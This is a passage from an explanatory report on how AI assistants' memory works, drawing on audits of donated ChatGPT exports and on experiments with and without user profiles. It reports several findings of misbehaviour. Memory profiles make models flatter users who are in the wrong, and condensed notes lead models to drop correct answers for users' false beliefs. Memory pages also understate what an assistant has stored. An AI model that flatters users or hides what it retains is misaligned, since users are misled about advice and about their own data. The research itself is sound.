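The same revision narrowed what Anthropic says about citations. Anthropic used to promise them whenever Claude referred to previous conversations, and now promises them when Claude does so "through search". Users can manage each entry separately, but Anthropic describes no link from an entry to the chat it came from, so they may not be able to trace its source.

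The system does seem to keep some of the necessary dates. In organizations with a custom retention period, Claude deletes entries that haven't changed for longer than that period. It can also remove part of an entry and keep the rest, so it presumably records when it wrote each part. Anthropic's help page doesn't mention showing these dates to users. However, Anthropic's prompt for importing memories from another assistant, which Willison (2026) reproduced, requests the date of each entry where available and the user's own words "verbatim where possible".

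Memory also has to be on for users to delete entries. If the owner of a work account turns memory off for the whole organization, the entries remain in storage, but members can't read or delete them. Until at least late August, turning memory off for the organization erased everyone's entries. Users who control their own settings can choose "Reset memory", which permanently deletes all entries, including those in projects.

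### Health, beliefs and numbers Claude won't keep

By default, Claude does not save information about subjects such as health, race, religious beliefs, politics or gender identity. The first time it declines to save something for this reason, it shows a notice from which the user can turn on "Include sensitive topics in memory". With the setting on, Claude shows a notice each time it saves sensitive information. If the user turns the setting off, Claude removes the sensitive information it has saved.

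Claude does not save some kinds of information to memory even if the user asks it to, including government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history and immigration status. It is supposed to tell the user when it declines to save something for this reason.

These rules apply to the entries, not the chats. By default, a user who asks whether night shifts are a bad idea with epilepsy will find no entry about the illness, but the chat stays in their history, and on a paid plan Claude can search for it. To keep the question out of both their history and Claude's searches, they would need to delete the chat or use an incognito one from the start.

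One switch also covers every sensitive subject. Anthropic suggests that people might turn it on so Claude could take a gluten allergy into account when planning meals. But doing so also allows entries about depression or religion, and the user has to watch the notices and delete any unwanted entries.

A fixed list can also miss what people care about. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had told an assistant something and later wanted it forgotten. They sorted these into 15 categories, including some that the usual lists leave out, such as moments of emotional vulnerability. They recruited only people who had had this experience, so the study can't show how common it is. They propose a standing rule for each category instead, which would let the user with the allergy allow food and exclude the rest.

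Anthropic's examples also leave out money, apart from account numbers. In *FORGETMENOT*, Claude stored every financial fact about the invented users, including income and credit score, without being asked to. The audit took place before the August setting, so Claude may treat income differently now. Anthropic's list ends with "other similar areas", which may or may not include income.

### Is the list everything the model receives?

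Anthropic says that everything Claude remembers is under Topics. It doesn't say whether the model receives all of those files in every chat or opens only the relevant ones, or whether the model sees exactly the same wording as the user. Khemani gave his talk before the July switch, so his finding about the raw profile doesn't extend to the entries.

*FORGETMENOT* is the closest thing to an independent check. Its researchers mentioned 83 kinds of personal fact in ordinary chats from free accounts, deleted the chats, and then compared Claude's memory page with its answers to questions. They found evidence that Claude had stored 26 of the 83 (31.3%). The memory page showed 21 (25.3%), and the other five appeared only in Claude's answers.

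This gap is much smaller than ChatGPT's, whose page showed about half of what the researchers found, but it is hard to reconcile with "exactly what Claude remembers". The tests ran in June and July 2026, before and after the switch, and the results don't separate the two designs. A delay in updating the page might account for some of the missing facts.

Asking Claude "What do you remember about me?" revealed only five of the 83 facts, far fewer than looking at the page did. Requests to forget something may also be unreliable. In *HEAMS* (2026), a benchmark of six memory systems for AI agents, requests to delete or change a memory usually failed. That result may not apply to Claude's app, but it is a good reason to check Topics after telling Claude to forget something.

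The auditors also deleted all chats and memory, then waited 48 hours. Claude still disclosed a deleted fact in 2.1% of its answers on average, the lowest rate of the five assistants. In the accounts with ordinary chats, the rate was 0.6% or less. The model that graded the answers disagreed with human graders about 1% of the time, so a result that small could be grading error. In accounts whose chats had included pasted text with cues such as "remember", the rate reached 5.0% for direct questions, which is harder to attribute to grading error.

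Users can turn memory off for a single new chat to compare replies with and without it. This also stops Claude from searching old chats.

### Project memory leaves the project

In September 2025 Anthropic gave each project its own memory and called this separation "a safety guardrail that keeps sensitive conversations contained". A user could discuss a confidential job offer in one project without affecting chats elsewhere.

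That boundary is no longer the default. Claude still saves what it learns in a project to that project, but if account memory is on, it can now also use that material in chats outside projects. To keep a project separate, the user has to open its page and turn off "Use account memory". The help page still described separate project memories around the end of August 2026, and the release notes up to 12 November have no entry for the change. Someone who set up a project in 2025 because of the boundary would have to reread the help page to learn that they now need to turn this setting off to keep it.

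## Two audits of donated ChatGPT data: what outsiders learned while entries could be exported

Much of what outsiders know about ChatGPT's memory comes from people such as Willison and Khemani, who investigated their own accounts. In 2026, two research teams instead studied saved memories in ChatGPT data that users had downloaded and donated. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* appeared in February and covers 80 users, mostly in the US and Europe. In September, Zaman and Hoque published an audit of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

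Both teams studied the list of saved memories, not the running profile. ChatGPT was already writing profiles for many users when the participants donated their data, but neither team describes finding one in an export.

### Finding the entries in an export

OpenAI and Anthropic publish research on how people use their assistants. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, in *How People Use ChatGPT*, point out that these reports sort conversations into categories the company chose in advance and give only summary statistics. Outside researchers can't reclassify the conversations or study questions the company didn't ask. A data export contains the conversations themselves, and people in the EU have a legal right to request one.

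The 80 users in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* came from a larger group. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited this group of 300 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity on ChatGPT, and received $5 for donating their conversations. Zaman and Hoque used exports from 1,252 people on a similar site, Clickworker, and left out those who had sent ten messages or fewer.

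Old chats are useful evidence because most donors wrote them before anyone asked to see them. Karnam and colleagues contrast them with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a free chat service whose users know others will see what they write and may write differently as a result.

An export stores each conversation as a chain of linked messages, including those between the model and the bio tool. The researchers searched the files for "model set context updated", the tool's reply to each new entry. From each reply, they followed the links back to the model's message, which contained the entry, and then to the user's message before it. For the remark about Lisbon, this would lead from the tool's reply to the entry "User is thinking of moving to Lisbon" and then to the question about visas.

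The search found 2,050 entries in 1,058 conversations from 65 of the 80 users. Users sent 22,971 messages in those conversations, so even in chats where ChatGPT saved something, it saved only about one entry for every eleven user messages.

The researchers couldn't see some entries, because an export can't restore deleted chats, according to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*. If a donor had deleted the conversation about Lisbon, the export would not have included the entry, even if it was still on their list. People may be more likely to delete their most private chats, in which case both audits would understate how much sensitive information ChatGPT had saved.

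### How few entries users had asked for

To count requests, *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* searched the users' messages for terms such as "remember", "note that", "store", "save" and "forget". It found such terms in 84 of the 2,050 cases, or 4%. Only 25 users had made any requests.

Zaman and Hoque listed phrases that ask ChatGPT to remember something in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, including "lembra disso" and "yaad rakhna". To catch misspellings, they counted any phrase at least 80% similar to one on the list. They chose 80% after reading 200 messages, because a lower threshold counted questions such as "do you remember the news?" and a higher one missed obvious typing errors. By this method, users had requested 4.64% of 7,051 entries, and ChatGPT had saved the other 95.36% unprompted.

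Garimella made a third count in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, using what appear to be the same donated exports, and found signs of a request for only 0.6% of the entries.

| Analysis | Users with entries | Entries | Search for requests | Share requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* | 65 | 2,050 | Keywords | 4.1% |
| Zaman and Hoque | 766 | 7,051 | Keywords in four languages, with allowance for misspellings | 4.64% |
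| Garimella | 766 | 12,112 | Not explained | 0.6% |

The two larger analyses both cover 766 users, but their entry counts differ by about 5,000, probably because Zaman and Hoque combined all the entries from each conversation and counted them as one. If so, ChatGPT saved an average of 1.7 entries in each of those conversations, close to the 1.9 in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*.

Keyword searches can count messages that aren't requests to save anything and miss some that are. A search might count "Which store sells prickly pear syrup?" because it contains "store", but miss "From now on, call me Sam" because it contains no keyword. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* also lists only English keywords, although 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages, so its search may have missed an Italian user's "ricorda" ("remember").

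These mistakes would have to be very large to change the main result, that ChatGPT added most entries without being asked. Even if users had made five times as many requests as the keywords caught, ChatGPT would still have added about four-fifths of the entries on its own. The two keyword counts also agree closely, although the donors lived in different parts of the world. Users could read and delete every entry, including those they hadn't requested.

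Users may still welcome an entry they didn't request, like the one about the toddler who loves jellyfish. Zaman and Hoque go further and write that ChatGPT saved the entries without users' consent, but the exports can't establish this because they don't show which users knew about memory and chose to leave it on.

In their own tests, Zaman and Hoque also found that the "memory updated" notice didn't appear every time ChatGPT saved something, so a user who relied on the notices could have missed an entry. They don't report how often the notice was missing, and they couldn't have worked it out from the exports.

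### What ChatGPT chose to keep

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label the entries. The model labeled 28% of them as containing personal data and 7% as containing data specially protected under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Specially protected data covers subjects such as health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, and health was the most common of these. Among users, 54% had at least one entry with specially protected data, and 35% had one about health.

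The 28% figure would be higher under the legal definition. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, which would normally include "User likes Nirvana" in a named person's account. The researchers told GPT-4o to look for details such as names, addresses and aspects of a person's economic or social identity, and gave a language preference as an example of information that is not personal. The figure is therefore closer to the share of entries with identifying details.

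GPT-4o's labels for personal data were also fairly unreliable. Two of the researchers labeled 100 of the English entries and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with the model only 74% of the time. They don't say whether the model tended to find too much personal data or too little. With that much disagreement, a figure as small as 7% could be much too high or much too low.

The labels for psychological content were more dependable, with 93% agreement between the model and the researchers. According to these labels, 52% of the entries described something about the user's mind, such as a feeling, belief or wish. One entry recorded that the user feared failure, particularly over major career decisions. Another described a user who felt lonely at times despite having friends and family.

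Most psychological entries were much less intimate than these. The category covered anything a person wanted or preferred, such as work-life balance or shorter answers, and 73% of its entries contained a desire of this kind. Emotions appeared in 14% of psychological entries, or about 7% of all entries. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT favored lasting goals over passing moods because goals are more useful in later conversations.

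Garimella had GPT-5 label the larger set and judged about 65% of the entries mundane, such as a note that the user was building an app with a particular programming tool. The exceptions included a database username and password that a student had typed while asking for help with homework. One user's entry listed six medicines, most with doses.

More than a quarter of the 766 users had entries that identified someone else, such as a child, a former partner or a coworker. Users could find and delete these entries, but the people described could not, and would probably never learn that the entries existed. Garimella calls the analysis a first pass that took a few hours and warns that some results may be wrong.

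### How closely the entries followed the user's words

An entry the user didn't request can still be accurate. To test accuracy, *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* measured how many of an entry's words also appeared in the text it might have come from, starting with the message that triggered the entry and adding more text in three steps. At each step, GPT-4o also rated how well the text supported the entry, from 1 (unsupported or contradicted) to 5 (directly stated).

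| Text compared with the entry | Average word overlap | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The user's message just before the entry | 47% | 3.4 |
| That message and the user's earlier ones in the same conversation | 63% | 4.11 |
| The same messages, plus earlier entries from that conversation | 70% | 4.11 |
| All of the above, plus entries from past conversations | 84% | 4.25 |

The last overlap figure, 84%, is the average share of an entry's words that also appeared in the comparison text. It doesn't measure how many entries were accurate, so it doesn't support the researchers' claim that 84% of the memories are "directly grounded in user context". They call the comparison text the "full user history", but its only record of past conversations was the entries ChatGPT had saved from them. Adding those entries, which ChatGPT wrote, accounted for the whole rise from 63% to 84%.

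Suppose a user writes "I am thinking of moving to Lisbon" and ChatGPT saves "User is moving to Lisbon". Three of the entry's five words appear in the message, so the overlap is 60%. Adding an unrelated earlier entry to the comparison, "User is vegetarian", which contains "user" and "is", raises the overlap to 100%. The Lisbon entry is still wrong because it leaves out "thinking of". Many saved memories begin with the same few words, so this kind of match probably explains some of the increase to 84%.

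GPT-4o's ratings are better evidence, because a model can detect when a missing phrase changes the meaning. When given the most text, it rated 77% of the entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported, and 4% as unsupported or contradicted. The last two groups make up about 185 entries, or nearly three for each user who had any.

Including ChatGPT's own entries raised the average rating only slightly, from 4.11 with the user's messages alone to 4.25. Some of that increase could be inflation, since a false entry about Lisbon might appear to support a second one. The average was only 3.4 for the single triggering message, which suggests that many entries depended on something the user had written earlier in the conversation.

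Some low ratings were undeserved. The judge marked one user's name as unsupported because ChatGPT had taken it from an uploaded file that the judge couldn't see. Other entries did go beyond the conversation. When one user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". The judge called this weakly supported, since the user could have been making a playlist for a friend.

The researchers checked 50 of the judge's ratings and agreed with about 94% of them, so most entries probably reflected what users had written. But donors weren't asked in either audit whether their entries were true, and an entry that matches a conversation can later go out of date. For example, Khemani's saved trip to Bengaluru would have scored well on both tests long after he had left.

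### Rewriting a message before sending it

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* also proposes a tool called Attribution Shield, which would warn users what ChatGPT might remember from a message and suggest a less personal version. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" To build it, the researchers trained smaller language models on memory entries and messages from five users to predict what ChatGPT would save.

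The researchers tested the rewriting on about 36 messages. GPT-4o rated at least 94% of the rewrites as revealing less about the user, and the researchers thought around nine in ten kept the message useful. They didn't check what ChatGPT saved from the rewrites when memory was on, so the tool's effect on real memory is unknown. A general question works badly when the answer depends on personal details, such as the user's age or other medicines.

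### Two answers about health

Zaman and Hoque focused mainly on health. To protect the donors' privacy, they used a model they could run on their own computers, Llama 3.3, to analyze both the conversations and the saved memories. The model assigned each one a type of health information and a privacy risk score from 1 to 5. It classified 41.11% of the entries as health disclosures but scored 81.69% of all entries as 1, or no risk.

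The two figures can't both be right, because the instructions reserved a score of 1 for text with no personal health data, so every health disclosure should have scored at least 2. They also specified a score for each type of information, so it is possible to see where the labels and scores diverged.

| Type of information | Entries with this label | Score the instructions called for | Entries with that score |
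|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender or job; diet, exercise and other habits | 2,301 | 2 (low) | 911 |
| Symptoms; harmful living conditions | 208 | 3 (moderate) | 124 |
| Names of hospitals, clinics or doctors | 187 | 4 (high) | 160 |
| Medical record numbers; stigmatized conditions | 203 | 5 (extreme) | 96 |
| All health disclosures | 2,899 | 2 to 5 | 1,291 |

At least 1,608 entries, more than half of the supposed health disclosures, must therefore have had both a health label and a score indicating no personal health data. Most of the gap is in the first row. Age, gender and occupation were supposed to count only as background to a user's medical question, but a saved memory doesn't usually include the question. Llama may have labeled an entry such as "User is a software engineer" as health information because it mentioned a job, then scored it as harmless because it didn't involve health.

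The instructions may have encouraged this. They listed seven types of health information for the model to choose from and mentioned "No Privacy Risk" only in the scoring rules.

Zaman and Hoque report that Llama was right in 94% of the 200 cases they reviewed, and that all its mistakes were borderline cases between scores 3 and 4. That can't be true of the saved memories, where the labels and scores conflict in at least 23% of cases. They don't say how many of the 200 were memories rather than conversations. The labels and scores are much more consistent in the conversations, where 21.31% were marked as health disclosures and 78.87% were scored as no risk.

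The higher scores probably better show how often ChatGPT saved clearly medical information. About 5% of the entries scored 3 or more, which covers symptoms, named clinics and stigmatized illnesses. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, 7% of entries contained specially protected data, and 61% of those included health information, or about 4% of all entries. The two audits counted entries differently and used different definitions, but both results are close to 5% and far below 40%.

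Zaman and Hoque also argue that ChatGPT turned passing symptoms into permanent facts. Their counts don't support their claim that it was also especially likely to keep high-risk diagnoses. High and extreme risk scores were equally common in conversations and memory, at 3.6%. Stigmatized conditions made up 8% of the health disclosures in conversations and 5% of those in memory, and the share of symptoms fell from 16% to 4%.

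The first claim is plausible but untested. One of the researchers' examples describes a user with "a persistent dry cough". If the user had only asked about a cough that week, the entry would still present the cough as current in every later chat. The researchers had each entry and the message before it, so they could have counted how often ChatGPT dropped a phrase such as "since Tuesday". They give only a handful of examples, in which Llama had replaced identifying details with invented ones.

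### Who gave their chats away

Neither group of donors represents ChatGPT's users as a whole. Every donor had signed up to a website for paid tasks, knew how to download their data, and was willing to let strangers study it. About two-thirds of the users in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* and three-quarters of those in the larger audit were under 35, and both groups were mostly male. Zaman and Hoque acknowledge that their donors' technical skills may set them apart from others in the same countries.

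This matters most for the figures on sensitive information. Someone who has discussed an affair or an addiction with ChatGPT may not hand over the conversation for $5. But the requirement of 100 conversations selected people who had given ChatGPT many chances to save something. The first effect would lower the figures and the second would raise them, so the true share of users with a health entry could be higher or lower than 35%.

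Selection seems less likely to explain the finding about requests, because people who know how to find and download their data are probably more likely than most to know that they can tell ChatGPT to remember something. If so, requests may be even rarer among other users.

### What an export contains now

By the time Zaman and Hoque published their audit, the saved list was no longer ChatGPT's default. They wrote that, "to the best of our knowledge", ChatGPT's export no longer contained the memory entries, but they don't describe how they checked. They also looked for a comparable record of memories in exports from Claude and Gemini and found none.

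OpenAI's documentation neither confirms nor rules this out. At the start of December, its export page described a ZIP file with "your chat history and other relevant account data", including the conversations and a viewer that explains the other files. The page doesn't mention memory. On another help page, OpenAI warns that uploading exported conversations to a different account won't transfer memories, but this only describes what the new account does with the file, which could still contain them.

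The entries may be missing for at least two reasons. Background synthesis works between conversations, so the model may no longer send messages to the bio tool during a chat, leaving nothing to export. Or OpenAI may have started leaving those messages out of exports. Someone who still has the saved list could investigate by asking ChatGPT to remember a harmless fact, requesting an export, and searching it for the fact's wording and the tool's reply. Someone who kept an export from 2025 could also check whether a new export still contains the entries from the same chats.

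If Zaman and Hoque are right, researchers can no longer use new exports to count the memories users requested, compare an entry with the message that led to it, or collect examples to train a tool like Attribution Shield. They can still study what people tell ChatGPT, as Karnam and colleagues did, but not what it saved.

Donors could copy their saved list or memory summary by hand. A copied list would contain the entries but no links to the messages they came from. The summary would be even less useful, since OpenAI says it is incomplete.

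*FORGETMENOT* shows what researchers can do without exports. Its auditors supplied every fact themselves, so they knew what each assistant could have remembered. The gap they found between Claude's memory page and its answers was part of a wider pattern. Across five assistants, asking about one fact at a time revealed an average of 21 percentage points more than the memory pages did. But the auditors used only two invented people, and a few weeks of scripted chats can't reproduce what ChatGPT has gathered about a real person over several years.

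Other researchers can't recheck the two audits with better labels, because the donated conversations are too private to publish. The code for *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* is public, but the data will be deleted within three years of the study's end.

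## Does an unseen profile change the answers? Experiments with and without memory

Repeated trials with and without a user's memory can show whether memory changes the result, which a single picture with a "Half Moon Bay" sign couldn't. Researchers published several such experiments in 2025 and 2026. Most of the researchers supplied the memory themselves, because the companies don't offer their assistants' memory features through the interfaces that developers use. The results show how models react to text about a user, but not how often memory changes the answers in ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.

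### Personal advice with a profile attached

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges took their everyday questions to the study's chatbot, which ran on GPT 4.1 Mini. Each student sent 90 messages on average, and the researchers used a model to condense each student's conversations into a memory profile.

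They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong for not reacting more enthusiastically?" The forum had judged every one of the original posters to be in the wrong. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers and agreed with the majority of human annotators 81.5% of the time.

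| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the student's full chats | Change with the student's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

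When given a user profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro sided with users who were in the wrong, about three-quarters of the time, up from less than a third without one. On three of the models, the profiles also had a much larger effect than the conversations they came from did.

Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalize the answer, which came with the profile, increased sycophancy more than the facts in the profile did. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference to its sycophancy, and Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable even after reading conversations that had nothing to do with the student. If Jain and colleagues are right, sycophancy in a real assistant could depend as much on the company's instructions for using memory as on the memory itself.

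The students also rated explanations of political topics that the model wrote with and without their full chat histories. The histories brought the explanations closer to a student's views only when the model could infer those views. When it inferred them very accurately, the difference was a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

### What condensing leaves out

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, traced much of the problem to the step in which software turns a conversation into memories. They generated conversations in which a user held a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morality, then asked five models the relevant question. Each time, the model had either the whole conversation or only notes from Mem0, MemOS or Zep, memory systems that developers can add to their own products.

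The researchers measured how often a model gave up a correct answer for the user's mistaken one. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time when given the whole conversation and 41.2% when given Mem0's notes, which averaged 47 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2%. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, with GPT-5.2's rate rising from 1.1% to at most 3.7%.

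The notes tended to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's objection. With Mem0, it made almost no difference whether the assistant in the original conversation had supported the user or argued back. Zep kept more of the assistant's side, and its rate on moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7% when the assistant had objected.

The list of recent conversations that Khemani found in ChatGPT could have a similar effect. It left out the assistant's replies, which kept the assistant's mistakes out of the next chat but also kept out its corrections of the user.

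Most of the harm disappeared when the user in the conversation accepted the correction, with Mem0's rate on moral questions falling from 42.1% to 6.9%. When the user had been right and the model initially wrong, accurate notes led the model to the correct answer on 72–87% of moral questions and 38–43% of scientific ones.

### Memories in the wrong setting

Even an accurate memory can be out of place in an answer. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models sets of 4 to 16 invented memories, followed by a question. When the memories came from an unrelated part of the user's life, they distorted the median model's answers 53% of the time. When the question called for an objective answer, the median model deferred to the user's stored beliefs or self-image about 97% of the time.

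Everyday failure rates are probably much lower, because the researchers used a search procedure to find memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a case as a failure if even one of three answers was bad. The particular memories did matter, since models misused irrelevant memories between two and twelve times less often when the researchers swapped in memories from other cases. Failure rates also varied widely by model, from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3.

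Pulipaka and colleagues eliminated the misuse of irrelevant memories by strictly filtering which memories the models received, but the models then failed on 97% of the questions that needed a memory. *OP-Bench* (2026), which also used synthetic conversations, found that fixes applied after the memory search helped only a little and often made useful personalization worse.

Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, used plainer questions and much shorter memories. Six current models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, using the same ten search results each time. In most trials, a hidden message before the question contained one short memory and no instruction to use it. Across 3,000 trials, a memory that the user liked a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources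 cited.

Users might be less happy with another effect of memory. When models had a memory that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the election's integrity, the share of answers citing an article that contained misinformation or a conspiracy theory rose by an average of 6.3 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for most of the increase, citing such an article in 54% of its answers with the memory, up from 24% without it. The three OpenAI models never cited one. Even without endorsing an article, a citation brings it to the reader's attention.

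Hagar also tried the memory "The user keeps a houseplant on their desk", which had no detectable effect. So in this experiment, the content of the memory made the difference, not just the presence of extra text.

Some effects would be hard for a user to spot. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that models interpreted the same emotional scenario differently depending on the user's profile, and that several were more accurate for users with social advantages. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that details such as age, occupation or disability also changed the reasoning that four models gave for their answers, even when the answers remained plausible.

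### Experiments inside real products

For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste 13 questions into their own accounts. They also put the same questions to the same models through the developer interface, where the models had no information about a user. When asked to list five companies the user might like, the models named Tesla 93% of the time through the developer interface but 35% of the time in people's accounts.

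The difference could come from memory, custom instructions, the user's location or the company's own standing instructions. The researchers didn't have people ask again with memory off. That comparison is easier now because Gemini can regenerate a reply without personalization and ChatGPT offers temporary chats with or without memory.

Researchers can also build a memory inside a new account, but this is slow. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action* (2025), a team opened two ChatGPT accounts and tried to get ChatGPT to remember a political persona in each. Their first attempt stored nothing, so they had to discuss the issues with ChatGPT and answer its questions. One memory took eight prompts.

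### How a passing mood could become a trait

Small effects like these could build up through the loop Khemani describes, in which the profile influences a chat and the chat then influences the profile's next revision.

Suppose a user writes during a bad week in November, "I can't face seeing anyone this week." Background synthesis records this as "Finds socializing draining", leaving out "this week". In January the user asks for birthday ideas, and the assistant suggests a quiet dinner at home. The user would have been just as happy with a party, but replies, "Sure, sounds nice."

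The system now has two conversations that seem to agree, although the profile prompted the second one. It records "Introverted; prefers quiet evenings at home". In April the user asks about changing careers, and the assistant recommends jobs with little human contact. The user never said they were an introvert, but each step looked reasonable at the time.

If the user had answered in January, "Actually, I love parties", the system might have corrected the profile, since the memory systems that Bensal and colleagues tested responded well to retractions. But people retract a statement only if they know it's on record, and a user can't tell from a suggestion for dinner at home that it came from a line in a profile.

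None of these experiments followed the whole loop in a deployed product, though there is evidence for parts of it. In the case of Khemani's imaginary trip to Turkey, ChatGPT turned a tentative remark into a fact. About half of the saved memories in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* described a user's feelings, beliefs or wishes, so memory does contain the kind of material the loop needs. The experiments show that a line of memory can change an answer. Evidence is missing for the last step, in which an answer shaped by the profile leads to a chat that strengthens the profile. To test that step, researchers could run two accounts through the same questions for several months, mention the bad week in only one, and compare the profiles at the end.

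The closest observation comes from *PAIR* (2026), a study of a prototype AI companion. One participant had mentioned some occasional activities during setup and found that the companion later assumed they were regular ones. Six participants said the companion took their feedback into account, while nine said their corrections didn't last or that they had stopped making them.

### When people prefer the answer with memory

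Changing an answer can also improve it. In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT got better at recalling facts and following preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) examined whether people prefer answers written with memories. 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. A model wrote one answer in each pair with nine memories about the person and the other with none.

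When the researchers told the models to use memories where relevant, people preferred the answer with memory 38.7% of the time and the one without it 41.9% of the time. When the instruction was to bring in personal context whenever possible, people preferred the answer without memory by 49.3% to 34.6%. The choice of model mattered more than the instruction. Under the first instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5 with memory, by 48.1% to 36.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro without it, by 59.5% to 30.7%.

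For each participant, the researchers picked the 15 pairs out of 100 in which memory made the biggest difference, so these figures don't describe a typical question. They also generated the answers outside ChatGPT. Still, AI judges chose the answers with memory much more often than the participants did, so a developer who relied on such judges would overestimate how much people like personalization.

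People in longer studies also had mixed reactions. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), some participants used a stress-management chatbot that remembered readings from a wearable device, and about four in ten of them praised its memory or its use of their data. Some participants without that feature wanted something like it. But in *Tailored to you* (2026), which ran over several sessions, memory made no significant difference to how competent or appropriate people found a chatbot, or to how much they regretted what they had shared.

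The timing of recall seems to matter a lot to people who use AI companions. One participant in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) felt more immersed when a companion remembered things unprompted. In another user's role-play, the companion abandoned a life-or-death conflict to soothe a fear of thunder it had remembered.

### What users know about memory

Many people have only a vague idea of what their assistant remembers. Of the 20 participants in *Biased or Personalized* (2026), 15 knew that ChatGPT could carry information from one conversation to another, but only 12 were familiar with features such as Memory or Temporary Chat.

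Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, mainly about ChatGPT, for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*. Some thought memory lasted only for a single conversation, while others thought it worked by retraining the model. One was unsure whether a memory function existed, and one AI researcher had never used it. Someone who thinks memory ends with the conversation may open a new chat to escape an unwanted influence, even though the product adds the same profile to every new chat.

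Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users for *AI Never Forgets*, and most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what ChatGPT remembered about them. They wanted to see and control more of its memory. They also thought the memory was accurate, so they would have little reason to look for a mistake like the trip to Turkey.

Small interview studies can't establish how many people misunderstand memory or how often they open the settings. Wang and colleagues asked their ChatGPT users whether they had known about the memory feature, but their paper doesn't report the answers.

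Asking for control in an interview is also easier than using it every week. Many people may prefer background synthesis because it spares them the upkeep that Khemani disliked in the saved list. The users who donated their data had rarely asked ChatGPT to save anything, perhaps because they were content with automatic saving or didn't know they could ask.

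## What parents, employers, courts and regulators can reach

People other than the user may also want to check what an assistant remembers. A parent may wonder what ChatGPT has concluded about a child, and a hospital may worry that a nurse's profile contains patients' details. Courts and regulators sometimes need to find out what a company has kept. Most of these parties can obtain the chats or turn memory off, but they can't see the memory itself.

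### Parents can switch memory off but not read it

A parent can link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's and manage some of the teenager's settings. One of these, "Reference saved memories", controls whether ChatGPT uses saved memories in its replies. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the setting is on by default where available but may initially be off in some regions, which OpenAI doesn't name. The teenager can't change it while the accounts are linked.

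Linking accounts doesn't let a parent read the teenager's conversations, and OpenAI describes no way for the parent to open the saved list or the memory summary. Tom's Guide's *You can control what your kids see in ChatGPT* suggests having the child type "What do you remember about me?" and then delete unwanted memories in the child's settings. This depends on the child's cooperation, and the question may also reveal little, as *FORGETMENOT* found with Claude.

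The parental setting is named after the older design, in which turning off saved memories also stops the use of chat history. For the newer system, OpenAI tells parents only that they can manage "supported memory controls", so it is unclear whether the setting covers the running profile.

A parent can delete ChatGPT's copy of a teenager's health data, without seeing it, by turning off the Health feature. This also disconnects the health data from ChatGPT, but any chats about it remain.

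Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does, the parent gets a notice and loses control of the settings, and the teenager can turn memory back on.

### Safety uses that continue when memory is off

OpenAI's staff can see more than a parent can. Trained reviewers look at serious concerns about self-harm or disordered eating before OpenAI notifies the parent of a linked account. The notification briefly describes the type of concern but contains no part of the conversation. Support staff can't give the parent a transcript either.

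ChatGPT can also use earlier conversations for safety even when memory is off. OpenAI limits this to "rare, high-risk situations", and according to its *Temporary Chat FAQ*, this also applies to temporary chats.

Without the exception, ChatGPT could miss the risk when someone who wrote about suicide yesterday asks today how many pills are dangerous. But the exception also means that the memory switch controls personalization, not every use of old chats. OpenAI doesn't say on these pages which situations count as high-risk or how far back ChatGPT can look. It also doesn't say whether ChatGPT searches old chats when needed or keeps separate notes for this purpose.

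### Employers can get the chats, and sometimes the saved list

An employer's access depends on the plan it pays for. On ChatGPT Business, the plan for smaller organizations, each member's memories belong to their own account and other members can't use them. But the workspace owner can turn memory off for everyone, and OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)* warns that this deletes their saved memories. On Claude, by contrast, members can't access the entries.

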